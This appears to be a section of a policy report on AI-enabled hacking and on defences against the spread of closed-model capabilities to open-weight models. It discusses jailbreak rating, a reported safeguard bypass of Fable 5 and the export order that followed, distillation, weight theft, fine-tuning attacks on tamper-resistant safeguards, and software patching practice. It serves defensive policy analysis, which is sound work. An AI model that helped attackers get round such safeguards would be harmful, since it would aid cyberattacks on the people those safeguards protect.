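Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives lower ratings to those that provide help attackers can get elsewhere. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have rated high, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, since blocking help that is available elsewhere mainly hurts defenders. It also means the least careful developer influences how much the careful ones block.

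### Slowing rivals

A thief who copies a closed model's weights immediately gets the newest capability, without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, a closed model of that size would take almost four days to copy through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of answers a second, so the limit would slow a thief much more than it slowed customers.

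Weight security keeps a theft from suddenly ending the lag, though it doesn't lengthen the lag. It has little downside for defenders, except that those who must keep their data in-house can't run the best closed models themselves.

Defences against distillation are meant to lengthen the lag. Developers can hide a model's full reasoning, detect requests that look like copying, and close fake accounts. If Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 is right, Fable 5's safeguards worked, but Z.ai's researchers switched to two models with weaker safeguards. Every leading closed developer would therefore need good defences. That is more realistic than getting every open-weight developer to hold back, because there are only a few leading closed developers and most are American.

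Nobody knows how much time this would add, because nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on copying. With these defences, honest users would face stricter account checks and see less of how a model reached its answer.

Chip export controls slow rivals' own training. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six months, as assumed earlier, halving a rival's computing power would add six months to its lag. But that assumption implied a Chinese lag in hacking at least twice as long as the actual one, so the added delay might be three months or less.

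Chip controls also take effect slowly, because China keeps the chips it already has, and the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned ones. They would do less to stop a developer from adding security training to an existing base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the controls hardly limit who can use it, since eight H200s are enough to run GLM-5.2 and attackers can rent or steal access to hardware. The controls do little harm to most defenders, except those who rely on Chinese open-weight models.

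### The June export order

In June 2026, the American government shut down two closed models within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, and the White House became concerned that China might gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards. Because the two products share one underlying model, a complete bypass of those safeguards would have amounted to access to Mythos 5. Anthropic says this bypass was far from complete.

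On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The order didn't apply to it, so foreign nationals could download GLM-5.2 while American security teams were locked out of Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but nobody could revoke access to copies that people had already downloaded.

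On 26 June, the department allowed a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, first on Anthropic's own platforms (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Glasswing's foreign members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

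The order probably kept little from attackers. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found the same vulnerabilities with several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

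Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its models back, so it had a reason to conclude that the bypass was minor. The government also had to act before anyone knew how much further the technique could go. That uncertainty would justify a pause of a few days to find out, but it is harder to see why the pause had to last 19 days.

Since the episode, Fable 5 has had a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The episode may also burden other companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether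 they need to check users' nationality.

### Voluntary testing and the bills in Congress

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce order, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

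The government can also influence closed developers informally. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. According to Martin, the National Security Agency had reportedly been urging developers to limit this kind of work.

The framework could add some time if testers find a weak safeguard before attackers do. But The Next Web reports that the framework doesn't seem to cover open-source models so far. Outsiders can't easily check whether that has changed, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

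Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

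The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, roughly three times the current lag between closed and open-weight models. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By then, if the lag stays the same, open-weight models would match the closed models of around the start of 2028. The law would come too late for today's models, though it might still affect later ones.

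A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. That would hold back the closed models whose lead gives defenders their advantage. Unless other countries also paused, open-weight developers abroad could use the time to catch up.

### Reaching a foreign developer

The US government can't order Z.ai to keep its weights private. It could forbid American hosting sites and cloud companies from offering Z.ai's models, but that would mainly inconvenience casual users. Some defenders would lose access to the models too, including security teams like Hugging Face's.

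The European Union's AI Act (2024) reaches further on paper. It applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and it doesn't exempt the most capable open-weight models from its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. A developer that sells subscriptions in Europe has a reason to comply, but withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

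In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China belongs to the G20, so the plan could at least include the government with direct authority over Z.ai and Moonshot.

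But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and none of the four subjects is a limit on publishing model weights, though independent checks before release would come closest. Britain's own National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, possibly before the G20 agrees on anything.

China's government could act sooner. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford University, who thinks China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber attacks. Criminals can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones, which gives Beijing a reason to reconsider, though there is no public sign yet that it has.

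Of these measures, the June order was by far the quickest, but it couldn't restrict an open-weight model. The European rules and a G20 agreement might influence what a Chinese company publishes next, but they depend on the company's commercial interests or its government's consent.

### Limits on open release

An open-weight developer can close the route that foreign governments can't, either by publishing later or by publishing a weaker model. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for less than two weeks. Waiting for software makers to fix the vulnerabilities the model found would have meant a delay of about four months, until late December, judging by Project Zero's disclosure deadlines.

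That would have delayed attackers by ten weeks at most, not four months, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November. Defenders who weren't among Z.ai's selected partners would also have waited, and Z.ai would probably have lost users to Moonshot. A staged release adds much more time if the leading open-weight developers agree on it.

The other option is to publish weights with safeguards that survive modification. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who trains the model further on harmful material, and adjusted the weights so that this extra training had as little effect as possible. The safeguards resisted many such attacks. But Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small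 changes to an attack's settings could defeat them.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start has worked better, at least in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and it didn't noticeably weaken the models' other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

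Hacking is a harder case, because a model needs many of the same skills to write and repair ordinary software. Moonshot removed security material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its improvement at writing exploits. Filtering the earliest stage as well might do more. But anyone with enough computing power could then add security training, as Z.ai did to its own model, and the safeguard would fail once someone did this and shared the result.

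Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders. A developer could reduce this loss by publishing the filtered weights and offering the full model to verified users through its own service. This would resemble Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moonshot has already trained both a filtered and a full version of its model.

### Repairing software faster

Defenders can also prepare for the spread instead of trying to prevent it. This leaves all the attackers' routes to a capable model open, but it doesn't depend on what any AI developer decides. Defenders can use the lag as a forecast. Martin quotes AISI's remark that it "gives advance notice of when frontier capabilities will be available" to anyone.

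Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to final releases sooner, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together. A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that a fix is public for *g* days before its release, users take another *u* days to install it, and an attacker needs *t* days to turn it into an exploit. Users are then exposed for

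*g* + *u* − *t*

days, or not at all if the result is negative. GLM-5.3 had up to two days for each attack on Firefox and needed as little as 12 hours, so the table assumes that *t* is one day. Mozilla's earlier median delay of 19 days supplies the first value of *g*, and the values of *u* are illustrative.

| Practice | *g* | *u* | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fixes, slow releases | 19 | 7 | 25 |
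| Public fixes, weekly releases | 3.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Fixes private until release | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Fixes private until release, installed in a day | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving to weekly releases, as Firefox and Chrome have both done, shortens the exposure by more than two weeks. Most of the remaining exposure comes from users who take a week to install the update. Keeping fixes private helps less, and only until the release, when attackers can compare the old and new versions even without source code, as the experiments on Windows showed.

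Both practices have drawbacks. Open-source projects rely on public review, and companies that build on a component need to see its fix before they can prepare their own. If a project shares the fix with them privately, more people can leak it. Faster updates leave less time for testing, and a hospital has good reason to fear a faulty update almost as much as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

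### Writing safer software

Faster repairs can't keep up indefinitely if developers add new flaws just as quickly. Many serious flaws come from languages such as C, which let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Vander Stoep and Rebert of Google report in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, after Google began writing most new code in safer languages.

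Google didn't have to rewrite all of Android, because flaws are concentrated in recent code. In the earlier model of a head start, halving the rate of new flaws also halves the lowest level the stock of flaws can reach. Existing C code remains a problem, but AI can help translate it, and Anthropic lists such translation among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow. A safer language doesn't prevent logic errors, such as the one that let attackers forge a login session in Rejetto's file server.

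Formal verification can rule out a whole class of failures. Programmers write down a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries. Once a property is proved, a stronger hacking model can't find an exception unless the proof rests on a wrong assumption.

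Until recently, formal verification was far too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made a property false.

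The proofs also suit maintainers who are short of time, because a computer can check them. Somebody still has to confirm that the proof covers the right property and describes the program people actually run. For example, the proofs for a library used with RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.
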